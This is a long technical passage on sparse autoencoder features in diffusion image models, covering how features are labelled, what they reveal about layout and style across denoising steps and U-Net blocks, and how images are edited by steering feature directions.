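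Conversely, sensitivity measures whether a feature is active when the image contains what its caption describes. For each caption, the team took the 100 prompts most similar to it from a set of 1.5 million, generated the images and measured how much of each image the feature covered.

| Feature active on | Images from matching prompts | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| any part of the image | 60% | 6% |
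| more than 10% of the image | 40% | 0.3% |
| more than 30% of the image | 27% | 0.1% |

The features respond far more often than chance, but on average a feature is absent from 40 percent of the images where its caption predicts it. Results also vary widely between features, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points in the first row. Surkov and colleagues suggest that some captions are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo sometimes ignores part of a prompt. The wording of the captions may also contribute, because they are used to search for similar prompts. Feature 7 has the caption "Feature predominantly activated by visual representations of dresses", in which seven of the eight words have nothing to do with dresses.

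For someone who wants to edit images, the causal test is the most relevant of these, and it can also be used to name features. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, a study of CLIP image embeddings, previews what each feature causes and reports that many features cause the same thing they activate for. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, name features this way in a vision-language model. They give the model an empty image, switch on one feature in its image encoder and ask the language model about the result. This method doesn't need a collection of top-activating images, but it only works on a model that can describe its own input, so an image generator would need a second model to describe its pictures.

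### Labels from segmented images

Tinaz and colleagues chose not to use language-model captions to name features in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They argue that captions inherit the captioning model's weaknesses, including errors in counting and spatial reasoning and a tendency to report objects that aren't there. The captions also depend on how the prompt is phrased. Surkov and colleagues, for instance, tell GPT-4o in their prompt template that a feature may stand for an object, a pattern, a concept or a place in the image, which may steer the answer toward one of those. Language models are also too expensive to run on many images per feature, so each caption is based on a few dozen at most.

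The small sample is probably the most serious of these problems. If one in ten of the images that activate a feature shows a second, unrelated thing, a random sample of nine would include none of them 39 percent of the time. Choosing the images with the strongest activations can make this worse if the second meaning activates the feature more weakly.

Instead, they annotated a large set of images once and used it for every feature. They generated images from 40,000 prompts and recorded the SAE activations during generation. Three existing vision models then annotated the finished images. RAM names the objects in an image, Grounding DINO locates each one, and SAM produces a mask that traces its outline.

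To compare a feature with a mask, Tinaz and colleagues rescale the feature's activation map to run from 0 to 1 and count every position above 0.1 as active. They then compute the intersection over union of the active region $A$ and the mask $M$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|} .$$

If this overlap exceeds 0.5, the feature gets the object's name. For example, if a dog covers 60 positions of a 16 × 16 grid, a feature active on 50 positions, 40 of them on the dog, has an overlap of 40/70, or 0.57, and gets the label "dog". A feature for the dog's eyes that is active on 6 positions, all on the dog, has an overlap of 6/60, or 0.1, and gets no label unless the annotation also contains a mask for the eyes.

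The result is a concept dictionary, which lists the matching object names for each feature. One entry contains lawn, golf course, grass and football field. Tinaz and colleagues summarize an entry by averaging its words' vectors from Word2Vec, an older language tool. This lets them compare features with each other and with the nouns in a prompt.

The labels become more consistent and distinct over the course of a run. Tinaz and colleagues scored how closely the names within an entry cluster around their average. The score rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.64 in the middle and 0.66 at the end, while the average similarity between different entries fell from 0.43 to 0.34. The features themselves may become more precise. Early features may also pick up more names by accident, because the masks come from the finished image and an early activation map only roughly matches where things end up.

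Labels based on object masks are a poor fit for features that represent something other than an object. Tinaz and colleagues saw features that were active roughly evenly across the whole image, and they suspect that these capture style, setting or mood. Such a feature can match only a mask that fills most of the picture, so any label it gets would be something like "wall" or "sky". When the team needed features for a cartoon look and for paintings, it chose them partly by looking at the images that activated them most strongly. A feature for a texture such as fur will also tend to get the animal's name, because the fur covers much the same region as the animal.

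The labels also can't distinguish features that are active in the same region. In a picture of a bowl of food, several features were active in the same place, and the team speculates that one might stand for food and another for roundness. The overlap rule would give both the same name. Captions based on each feature's top images could distinguish them, because the round things in the roundness feature's other images wouldn't all be food.

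The method doesn't remove model bias either, because RAM, Grounding DINO and SAM are trained models with errors of their own. Tinaz and colleagues found that the masks from these models were often less accurate than those they could predict from late SAE features. Still, segmentation and captioning fail in different ways. Segmentation gives a label with a location, which is useful for placing objects, while captions can cover style and texture but are less reliable.

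### Scoring explanations on FLUX

Shabalin and colleagues added automatic grading to the captions. They give Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that most activate a feature, with the active regions painted blue. The model describes the highlighted parts of each image, then writes one explanation for all of them. The same model then grades the explanation against one highlighted image at a time, returning a score between 0 and 1. They instruct it to be very critical and to mark down vague descriptions.

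Shabalin and colleagues ran this on layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, using a dictionary of 64,000 features with 64 active at a time, and compared the features with the model's own neurons. The SAE features scored higher, but it's hard to say by how much because the team published the distribution of scores without averages. A few neurons also scored extremely well. These were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning, and the team thinks they probably play a causal role in generation. The superposition hypothesis doesn't require every neuron to be unreadable, and some neurons seem to be more or less dedicated to a single concept.

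A high score means only that the judge found the explanation to fit regions where the feature is active. The judge does not check whether the feature is also active in other images that fit the explanation, so "dog" could score well for a feature that responds only to poodles. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that the pipeline may focus on simple properties such as color.

A stricter way to test an explanation of a feature is to use it to predict activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, for dictionaries of image encoders rather than generators. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. A language model from Google's Gemma family read the descriptions and activation values for five strongly activating images and inferred the concept. It then predicted the activation in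 every cell of ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, from the descriptions alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values, so an explanation that is too broad loses points on the random images.

With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, one dictionary had an average score of 0.35. When the team shuffled the descriptions, the average fell to about zero, so the score depends on what the images contain. In a survey on two features, the model's scores for 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with human participants' scores, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, because there were so few images.

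Across 27 combinations of dictionary type, encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. TopK dictionaries, the type most common in work on diffusion models, scored lowest, with no average above 0.16. That result may not carry over to diffusion models, because about a fifth of the features in the TopK dictionaries tested were active at once, compared with 10 of 5,120 in the first SDXL Turbo dictionaries. The scores also did not correlate strongly with reconstruction quality, so explained variance is a poor guide to how many features a user can name.

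### The price of a whole dictionary

The cost of naming has a part that grows with the number of images and a part that grows with the number of features:

$$\text{cost} = N\,(c_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{ann}}) \;+\; B\,S\,n\,(c_{\text{name}} + m\,c_{\text{judge}}) .$$

In the first part, $N$ is the number of images, $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating one and recording its activations, and $c_{\text{ann}}$ is the cost of annotating it. In the second, $B$ is the number of blocks, $S$ is the number of separate dictionaries per block, and $n$ is the number of live features in each dictionary. Each feature costs $c_{\text{name}}$ to name, plus $c_{\text{judge}}$ for each of the $m$ images on which a judge checks the name.

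Most of the work in captioning is in the second part, which takes one model call per feature. Surkov and colleagues describe two versions of the input. The shorter has 14 images (five inactive, four rising, five strongest) and masked copies of nine of them, or 23 pictures per call. The longer has nine rising images instead of four, which makes 19 images and 14 masked copies, or 33 pictures per call.

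The table shows both versions applied to three sets of dictionaries. The SDXL Turbo dictionaries have no dead features, so all 20,480 need a call. The Stable Diffusion 1.4 set has 18 dictionaries, one for each combination of three blocks, three stages and two passes. The last set is a single dictionary for CLIP image embeddings, with 60,620 of its 81,920 features alive. CLIP produces one vector for the whole image, so there is no activation map for making masked copies, and a call needs only 14 or 19 pictures.

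| Dictionaries | Features = model calls | Pictures, shorter version | Pictures, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, down.2.1 only | 5,120 | 117,760 | 168,960 |
| SDXL Turbo, four blocks | 20,480 | 471,040 | 675,840 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18 dictionaries | 92,160 | 2,119,680 | 3,041,280 |
| CLIP, all features | 81,920 | 1,146,880 | 1,556,480 |
| CLIP, live features only | 60,620 | 848,680 | 1,151,780 |

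Blocks and denoising steps multiply the number of features. Separate dictionaries for each of the 50 steps, across three blocks and two passes, would give 1.5 million features. Sharing a dictionary across steps avoids this, which is a practical reason to do it besides easier training. Predictors trained for single features would multiply in the same way.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a method for explaining language model features. The method tests and refines each explanation over 13 model calls, using about 17,000 tokens per feature. This costs $0.006 per feature with the small model GPT-4o mini and under $0.13 with frontier models. Captioning an image feature from 33 pictures should cost roughly the same, since the pictures come to 16,500 tokens if a vision-language model counts each one as 500. At these prices, captioning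 the features in the four SDXL Turbo dictionaries would cost about $120 with the small model and under $2,700 with a frontier model. Captioning the live CLIP features would cost about $360 with the small model and under $7,900 with a frontier model.

Checking the names can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, with $5 spent on explanations and $45 on scoring. The FLUX pipeline has the same imbalance because its judge looks at one image per call. Under 30 percent of the features in the FLUX dictionaries were dead, so a dictionary of 64,000 has at least 44,800 live ones. Judging ten images for each live feature takes at least 448,000 calls, on top of at least 44,800 for explanations.

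By these sums, one caption per feature is affordable even for a large dictionary. The cost objection of Tinaz and colleagues does hold for giving a language model as much evidence per feature as their own method uses. Showing it all 40,000 images for each of 20,480 features would take 819 million image inputs, which is unaffordable.

Their method takes almost no compute per feature. Three vision models process each of the 40,000 images once, for a total of 120,000 runs regardless of how many dictionaries the team labels. The comparisons that follow are simple arithmetic on small grids. Generating the images probably takes more compute, because 50 steps per image with classifier-free guidance add up to 4 million passes through the denoiser. Surkov and colleagues needed 50,000 for their one-step images.

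### Ways to economize

A user editing one picture needs to label only the features active in it. For a single prompt, Surkov and colleagues displayed the nine most active features in each of the four blocks. Captioning those takes 36 calls, compared with 20,480 for all the features. But without names for the rest, nobody can search the whole dictionary by text or check whether it contains features for, say, weapons.

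On-demand naming can also lead to naming a feature after whichever picture is on screen. Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" feature in a dictionary for the image encoder DINOv2 and found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most showed lamps. Even a single label should therefore draw on a large collection of recorded activations, so on-demand naming saves model calls but not image generation.

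Researchers who only want to compare dictionaries often explain just a sample of the features. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, explains at most 1,000 features per dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues used 100 or 200. A sample this size is enough to estimate how interpretable a dictionary is, provided it isn't limited to the most active features, but the features outside the sample remain unnamed.

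**Sharing one annotated image set** is how Tinaz and colleagues reduce annotation work, and it helps more with each added block or step. It also limits the vocabulary, since a feature can only receive a name that the tagging model used somewhere in the set. Any systematic error in the annotations affects every dictionary. The grid descriptions of Chiaburu and colleagues are a possible compromise, because they include colors, shapes and textures, and a text-only model can reuse them for any number of features.

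Skipping dead features saves 21,300 calls for the CLIP dictionary, or 26 percent, and none for SDXL Turbo. However, a feature that was never active in a sample need not be dead. A feature that responds to one image in 100,000 has a 61 percent chance of never activating in a sample of 50,000. *DLM-Scope* also drops features with fewer than an estimated 15 activations, because there would be little evidence on which to base an explanation. Safety checks often look for rare content, so anyone auditing a model should list the skipped features as unexamined.

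**Smaller models and cheaper checks can reduce the cost.** In tests by Chiaburu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.33, the same as a 26-billion-parameter one, but a 2-billion-parameter model scored only 0.20. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces five scoring methods that cost less than the previous standard. One scores how interpretable the effects of intervening on a feature are, and explains features that other methods miss.

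Skipping the scoring would save the most money, about nine tenths of the cost in the language-feature example, but users would no longer know which names to trust. That uncertainty matters more as dictionaries grow. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates feature descriptions for language models, suggests that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description that would activate the right feature in a small dictionary may miss it in a large one. For image editing, a sensible compromise is to caption features cheaply, then check only those a user is about to change by switching each one on and looking at the picture.

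## What the features show about how an image forms

A feature's heat map links activity in the denoiser to part of the finished image, but this evidence is correlational, because the denoiser might have produced the same image without that feature. Causal evidence comes from changing something during generation and checking whether the image changes as predicted. Research on diffusion models includes both kinds of evidence, and they sometimes conflict.

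### The layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues tested how early the features of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be used to predict where objects will appear. At each grid position, they took the object names that their segmentation method had given the most active features and combined them into a single Word2Vec vector. They then compared each position's vector with the vector for a noun from the prompt. The predicted mask for that noun consisted of the positions where the similarity exceeded a threshold.

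They ran this on 5,000 prompts that were not used to train the dictionaries or name the features. The score was again intersection over union, now between the predicted and actual masks. At the bottleneck, the average was already about 0.26 at the first step, before the denoiser had removed any noise and when the clean-image estimate showed nothing recognizable. Accuracy then rose and leveled off by the middle of the run. Late masks were sometimes more detailed. One for "church" left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features were active there instead.

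Two masks of equal size score 0.26 when they share about 41 percent of their area, so the features give a rough location rather than an outline. Some of the error comes from the measurement, because the bottleneck has only an 8 × 8 grid and the automatic annotations contain mistakes. The block on the enlarging path has a finer grid and gave more accurate masks.

Tinaz and colleagues don't compare 0.26 with the score of a trivial guess. Marking the whole picture for every noun would score the average share of the picture that each noun covers, which is large for words like "beach" or "field". Marking only the center would also do fairly well for many objects. The example masks suggest that the features do better than this, but the score alone doesn't show that.

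In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated images from 20,000 samples of starting noise and trained a detector to predict from the noise alone where an object would appear. For sports balls, it scored 0.325 on a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 1. A baseline detector trained on shuffled pairs of noise and object positions, which could learn only where objects usually appear, scored 0.201. The noise therefore contains information about position, but much of the score comes from objects' usual positions. The score fell to 0.091 when the detector also had to predict which of five kinds of object would appear, which the prompt determines.

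Ban and colleagues also have causal evidence from an experiment in which they took patches of noise that reliably attracted objects and copied them into other noise samples. Most of these patches produced an object at the new location more often than fresh noise with the same mean and variance. When the prompt specified an object on the right but the noise favored the left, 35 percent of images followed the prompt and 32.5 percent followed the noise.

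This suggests that the first-step result may occur because the denoiser matches the nouns in the prompt to places that the noise already favors. Tinaz and colleagues could also extract a coarse layout from the pass without a prompt, though less accurately. At the first step that pass receives only noise, so any layout information in its features must come from the noise.

### Editing at three stages

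To test what the features cause, Tinaz and colleagues edited the bottleneck during the first 20 of the 50 steps, the next 20, or the last 10. To change the layout, they strengthened an object's features in one quadrant of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. They did this for ten common objects and all four quadrants. An edit succeeded if a segmentation model located the object's center in the chosen quadrant, which would happen 25 percent of the time by chance.

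To change an image's style, they added a single feature across the whole image. They tested three features on 1,000 prompts: one associated with a cartoon look, one with paintings, and one with beach scenes with sea and sand. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the names in the feature's dictionary entry.

| Stage | Object in chosen quadrant | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in similarity | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
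|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(In their running text, the team swaps the early and final success rates for style. The values above follow their table.)

Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the early stage settles composition, the middle stage settles style, and the final stage changes only fine texture. The example images fit this account. In the early stage, steering the style features rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. In the middle stage, layout edits did not move the main objects but could turn them into something else. For example, an attempt to move a book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book.

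The evidence is strongest for layout. If each of the 40 combinations of object and quadrant had one image, there were 32 successes in the early stage and 14 in the middle stage, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The style results are less clear. Any rise in similarity counts as a success, so even an edit unrelated to the style could succeed about half the time. The target is also an average of object names rather than a word like "cartoon". The best evidence for the middle stage is the size of the rise, which was about three times that in the other two stages.

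The comparison between stages isn't quite even either. Layout edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The middle edits already distorted the image at 400, so a higher strength might only have damaged it further, but a test at equal strength would be more convincing. For style edits, the strengths were similar, but the team chose the three features from the middle-stage dictionary, partly by eye, and used the features with the most similar names for the other stages. Poor matches between these features could also explain why the early and final style edits did so little.

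Tinaz and colleagues point out another limit, caused by the U-Net. Skip connections carry activations directly from the shrinking path to the enlarging path, so information can bypass an edit at the bottleneck. Information can also bypass the edit through the pass without a prompt. The team suspects this is why early edits needed such a high strength. It also means that a failed edit doesn't prove the image was already settled. The team expects diffusion transformers to avoid the problem.

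A test without SAEs gave a different result for style. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from "a realistic photo of a person" to one of an old person. They then used a vision-language model to check whether the finished image showed the new concept. Across five models and about 800 concept descriptions, style, color, weather and time of day had to be introduced early in generation, while age and gender settled in the middle.

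Both results are causal, but they measure different things. A new prompt works only through the model's normal response to text, while a feature edit changes activations directly, at whatever strength the experimenter chooses. A prompt asking for a painting may therefore stop affecting the image when a direct edit can still make it look like one. The models also differ, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 wasn't among the five.

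Sammani and colleagues found that when a concept has to be introduced depends on the model and the context. In newer models based on rectified flow, a type of generator that follows straighter paths from noise to image, concepts had to be introduced earlier than in older models. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, also had to be introduced early. The three stages are therefore a reasonable guide to editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the bottleneck, but their timing does not hold for diffusion models in general.

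Late features also appear to represent more than texture. In the ReSAE dictionary, 21 percent of features change most at one of the last two transitions. The images that most activated one of these late features all showed necklaces on display busts. Yeung and colleagues do not establish what such features cause, so this one may only respond to a necklace that other parts of the denoiser have already produced.

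### The roles of different blocks

SDXL Turbo can produce an image in one step, so Surkov and colleagues looked at what each of its blocks contributes. They first switched off each of the 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and compared the images for five prompts. Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the size, orientation and framing of objects. Up.0.1 seemed to add most of the color and texture, while up.0.0 seemed to add local detail. The effect of mid.0 was subtle and hard to describe. Users of the model already called down.2.1 the composition block and up.0.1 the style block.

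The team then measured what the features in each block do:

| Block | Texture score | Color spread | Change inside active region | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 125.0 | 26.8 |

The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the word "texture" and an image generated from one feature with an empty prompt. Photographs of real textures score 0.18 and random images 0.13. Color spread measures how far the colors in a feature's active region differ from their average, so a low value means that the feature favors one color. The last two columns show how much pixel colors changed, on a scale up to 765, when the team strongly suppressed a feature. (The table's caption gives these two numbers in the opposite order, but that would contradict the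 paper's own conclusion.)

The results for up.0.1 are consistent with its being known as a style block. Its features produce texture-like images, are associated with consistent colors, and mostly affect the region where they are active. Features in down.2.1 change the rest of the image almost as much as the region where they are active, which would be expected if they control composition. The color result is correlational, while the other measurements come from interventions.

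Surkov and colleagues also compared how much each block's features matter for different kinds of edits. They used 296 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, their image-editing benchmark. The prompts in each pair differ in one visual aspect. For each pair, they ranked the features of all four blocks by how much more prominent each was in one image than in the other, then counted how many of the selected features came from each block. Up.0.1 supplied the most for changes of color, material, background and style, while up.0.0 supplied the most for the other categories, such as adding an object or changing a pose. Mid.0 and down.2.1 supplied few features.

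The low count for down.2.1 surprised the team, because its features had strong effects when they edited images by hand. The counting method probably explains this. Both images in a pair start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so they share most of their composition. If one shows a pig and the other a bunny in the same pose, features for a large animal in the center are active in both and cancel out in the ranking, even if both pictures depend on them.

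The count is therefore correlational. It measures where two activations differ, not how much each block contributes to an image. Surkov and colleagues also take the low count for mid.0 as a sign of little causal impact, but the small pixel changes in the table are better evidence for that. mid.0 may encode more abstract information, but its role remains unclear.

The findings on layout call for similar caution. Tinaz and colleagues could predict composition from all three blocks they studied and saw no strong specialization. But down.2.1 could still have a special role, because a later block can carry information about composition that an earlier one has already determined.

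Research on fine-tuning SDXL partly supports the idea that blocks specialize. B-LoRA, a method that trains small add-on weights in selected blocks, linked one block to content and another to style. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) builds on this with a causal test that gives one block a different prompt from all the others and checks what changes in the image. But *UnZipLoRA* (2024) found B-LoRA's split too coarse, because B-LoRA failed to recover what a stylized subject would look like without the style.

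*DuoLoRA* (2025) warns that B-LoRA's finding may not generalize and proposes instead that layers with a coarse grid handle content and layers with a finer grid handle style. By that rule, all four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied would handle content, because they all work on SDXL's coarsest grid. Up.0.1 is therefore probably the best of the four for changing style, but other layers may contribute to style too.

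The order across blocks also resembles the order across steps. When Surkov and colleagues edited SDXL over 25 steps, features in up.0.1 began to take effect later than those in down.2.1. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary on the same four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, so they could follow a concept across both. Down.2.1 had the largest share of the activation for most concepts, but its share generally fell during the run as the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. The five features that best represented a concept also changed. In down.2.1, their overlap with the top five at the first step fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

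These shares are correlational, and training may affect them because one loss term pulls each block's average feature values toward those of mid.0. Lei and Yao also found causal support for an early layout. When they suppressed the features for a horse or a motorcycle, a person could appear instead, often with the shape or position of the original object.

### What layers reveal about photographs

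In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared layers, noise levels and architectures using real photographs. They added noise to each photograph, passed it through the denoiser with an empty prompt and averaged a layer's activations over the image grid. They then trained SAEs with 32 active features on these averages. As a check on what information was available in each layer, they also trained lightweight classifiers on its full activation maps. The photographs came from four datasets: Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds), FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models), and the broader object collections Caltech-101 and ImageNet.

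To measure how specific the features were, the team took the ten images that activated each one most and calculated the standard deviation of their class numbers. A lower value means that the images came from fewer or closer classes. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| First enlarging block | 9.90 | 15.65 |
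| Second enlarging block | 8.59 | 21.33 |
| Third enlarging block | 9.67 | 25.61 |

Features in the second enlarging block were the most specific for pets, and some responded to a single breed, such as Persian cats. At the bottleneck, features grouped animals by pose or setting, such as dogs in profile. The bottleneck did best on the broader categories of Caltech-101 and also on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to tell a ship from an elephant but not one breed from another.

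Awkwardly, this measure depends on how the classes are numbered. Five images from class 1 and five from class 3 have a standard deviation of 1, while five from class 1 and five from class 31 have a standard deviation of 15, although both sets mix two classes equally. With 37 pet breeds, ten random images would score about 10, so even 8.59 is only modestly better than chance.

The classifiers provide stronger evidence. At a low noise level, they identified pet breeds with 70 percent accuracy from the bottleneck and 89 percent from the second enlarging block. However, the classifiers used the layers' activations rather than the SAE features, so their accuracy shows what information a layer contains but not how well the SAE separates it. The second enlarging block also has a finer grid, which may have given its classifier an advantage.

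The team tested six noise levels between 0 and 500, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. Features were most specific to pet breeds at level 25 and to Caltech-101 objects at level 200. This fits the idea that broad categories are available while an image is still noisy and fine distinctions come later.

In a diffusion transformer, the middle blocks were the most informative about breeds, and the best one reached the same 89 percent. Kim and colleagues did not find features there that grouped images by pose, although they had found such features at the U-Net's bottleneck. The roles of U-Net blocks may therefore not carry over to transformers.

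All of these results are correlational, because the experiments didn't change any features during generation. A denoiser can contain information that identifies a Persian cat without using it to draw one.

### From active to used

Active features often affect the image as expected, but even an interpretable one can have little visible influence. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features in each block for a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In down.2.1, suppressing features often removed what their heat maps highlighted, including strings of lights, tents and people in the background. In up.0.0, suppressing or strengthening features had the expected effect for six of the nine. The three exceptions included an interpretable feature that was active on pavilions.

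An active feature may have no effect because later layers don't respond to its direction or because other features carry the same information. Similarly, a classifier trained on activations can detect information that the model doesn't use. Surkov and colleagues could predict an image position's coordinates from the inputs to the four blocks with 96 to 99 percent accuracy. This shows that the blocks receive information about position, but not whether or how they use it.

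Adding a feature at high strength shows that its direction can change an image, but the model may rarely use that direction on its own. Removing a feature is a more direct test of whether an image depends on it. In the sloth example, however, the team subtracted six times the feature's contribution, when subtracting it once would have removed it. The extra subtraction pushed the activation in the opposite direction, which can change an image even if the feature was unimportant. A cleaner test would subtract the contribution once and compare the result with removing an unrelated feature of similar size.

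## Changing an image by adding a feature's direction

To edit an image with a dictionary, a user chooses a feature, a region of the picture and a strength. While the generator runs, the editing program adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations in that region. Surkov and colleagues write the edited residual update at position $(i,j)$ as

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha\,M_{ij}\,f .$$

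Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the block's original update, $f$ is the decoder direction, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Every decoder direction in these dictionaries has length 1, so the steering strength $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector. A negative strength subtracts the feature.

In the team's app, SAEPaint, users paint the mask with a brush. In one demonstration, the team added several up.0.1 features one after another, each in its own hand-drawn region, without affecting the rest of the picture. Painting works less well in some other blocks because the mask controls only where the program adds the direction, and later layers can spread the effect across the image, as happens with many features in down.2.1. In a run with several steps, users also choose when the edit starts, and a later start keeps more of the original picture.

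For FLUX, the team trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the updates of layer 18. The team got high-quality edits by adding a feature's direction to the output of that layer and every later layer. The SAE was trained only on one-step generation, but example images show that the edits also work in four-step runs and in 25-step runs of FLUX.1-dev, a related model.

### Keeping the original activation

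An editor could instead change the feature's value in the SAE's code, which is its list of activation values, and decode the result. Since the decoder is linear, this would turn the reconstruction $h'$ into $h' + \alpha f$. Adding the direction to the original activation $h$ gives

$$h + \alpha f = (h' + \alpha f) + (h - h') .$$

The two edits differ by $h-h'$, the reconstruction error. Decoding discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, while adding to the original keeps it.

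The reconstruction tests on SDXL Turbo showed that the autoencoder's reconstruction error changes the image even without an edit, so decoding the code would add that change to every edit. Tinaz and colleagues avoid decoding for the same reason.

The toy dictionary with features for fur and candlelight shows the arithmetic. Its example patch has the activation (5, 1, 1, 1), which the encoder reads as fur 4 and candlelight 3. Adding candlelight with strength 4 gives

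$$(5,1,1,1) + 4\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = (7,3,3,3).$$

Decoding the edited code, with fur at 4 and candlelight at 7, would instead give (7.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5). Every coordinate is off by 0.5, the same error as before the edit.

Running the encoder on the example's edited activation, (7, 3, 3, 3), shows that the edit raised candlelight from 3 to 7 as intended. It also raised fur from 4 to 6, because the two directions overlap. In a real dictionary, features for related things may also have similar directions, so an edit to one can strengthen the other.

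### Edits under classifier-free guidance

SDXL Turbo runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so the plain formula is enough. SDXL uses guidance, which involves one pass with the prompt and one without, so an editor has to decide how to apply the feature in each. Surkov and colleagues tested three ways of adding a tiger-texture feature. When they added it in both passes, the texture did not appear, even at twice the strength used in the other two tests. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt worked, and adding it there while subtracting it in the other pass worked best.

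The guidance formula suggests why. Suppose that adding the feature changes the noise prediction by $\delta$ in either pass, and that subtracting it changes the prediction by $-\delta$. Guidance gives the pass with the prompt a weight of $1+w$ and the other pass a weight of $-w$, so the combined prediction changes by:

- $(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta$ with the feature added in both passes
- $(1+w)\delta$ with the feature added only in the pass with the prompt
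- $(1+w)\delta + w\delta = (1+2w)\delta$ with the feature added in one pass and subtracted in the other

Yeung and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a guidance scale of 7.5, which corresponds to $w = 6.5$. At that setting the three changes are $\delta$, $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$. These are rough estimates, because a real denoiser doesn't respond in exact proportion to the edit and the two passes respond differently. They explain why editing both passes still didn't work when the strength was doubled. They also mean that a strength that works at one guidance scale may be too weak or too strong at another.

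### Choosing the strength

An edit that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong distorts the picture. The right strength depends on the feature and the image. For a feature that adds animal ears, Surkov and colleagues used a strength of 5 on a picture of a pirate and 3 on one of a cat.

Setting the strength by hand takes trial and error, so researchers also scale it to a measurable quantity. The table compares the scaling rules on the toy example. Each rule adds candlelight with strength 4 to the fur patch, where the code is fur 4 and candlelight 3. The last column shows the same setting on a plain patch, where only an unrelated feature is active, with a value of 2. Candlelight is assumed to average 2 when active.

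| Strength proportional to | Multiplier | Added to fur patch | Added to plain patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (set by hand) | – | 4 | 4 |
| the feature's own value at that position | 4/3 | 4 | 0 |
| the feature's average value when active | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| the norm of the code at that position | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |

Scaling by the feature's own value strengthens or weakens what is already in the image but cannot introduce anything new. Surkov and colleagues used this rule to study the features active in a given image. Scaling by the average active value makes strengths more comparable between features, and they used it to show what single features produce with an empty prompt.

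Tinaz and colleagues scale the strength by the norm of the code because they found that no fixed strength worked well for different objects. The norm is the square root of the sum of the code's squared values (5 for the fur patch), so the changes are larger where the SAE detects more. For style edits, they also divide by the sum of the norms over the whole grid, which makes the strengths at all positions add up to the chosen number. On the bottleneck's 8 × 8 grid, a setting of 64 would add an average of 1 per position. Their layout and style strengths are therefore on different scales.

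*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) describes a program that searches for a suitable range of strengths when editing the prompt's vectors. The program generates images at several strengths and measures how different each one looks from the next. It then adjusts the strengths until these differences are about equal, and adds another strength wherever a difference is still too large. It also drops strengths whose images are too close to the unedited picture or too far from it. The search took about 14 images and 26 seconds per prompt. Because the program compares only finished images, an editor could probably use it for SAE features too, with a different starting range.

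### A benchmark for feature edits

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, whose prompt pairs they also used to compare blocks, to measure how well edits work and how much they change the picture. The pairs come from PIEBench, an existing benchmark for editing images with prompts, and fall into nine categories:

| Category | Pairs | Example of original → edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | bunny → pig |
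| Add object | 27 | black hair → black hair with flowers |
| Delete object | 43 | lion at a table with a laptop → without the laptop |
| Change content | 21 | calm woman → laughing woman |
| Change pose | 20 | dog lying down → dog jumping up |
| Change color | 30 | black raven → white raven |
| Change material | 26 | young man → young robot |
| Change background | 46 | woods at night → city at night |
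| Change style | 47 | photograph of a clown → clown in pixel art |

The team considered the first 50 pairs in each category and kept only those where both generated images showed everything relevant and a segmentation model outlined exactly the right parts. The 296 remaining pairs are therefore favorable cases, in which the generator had followed both prompts.

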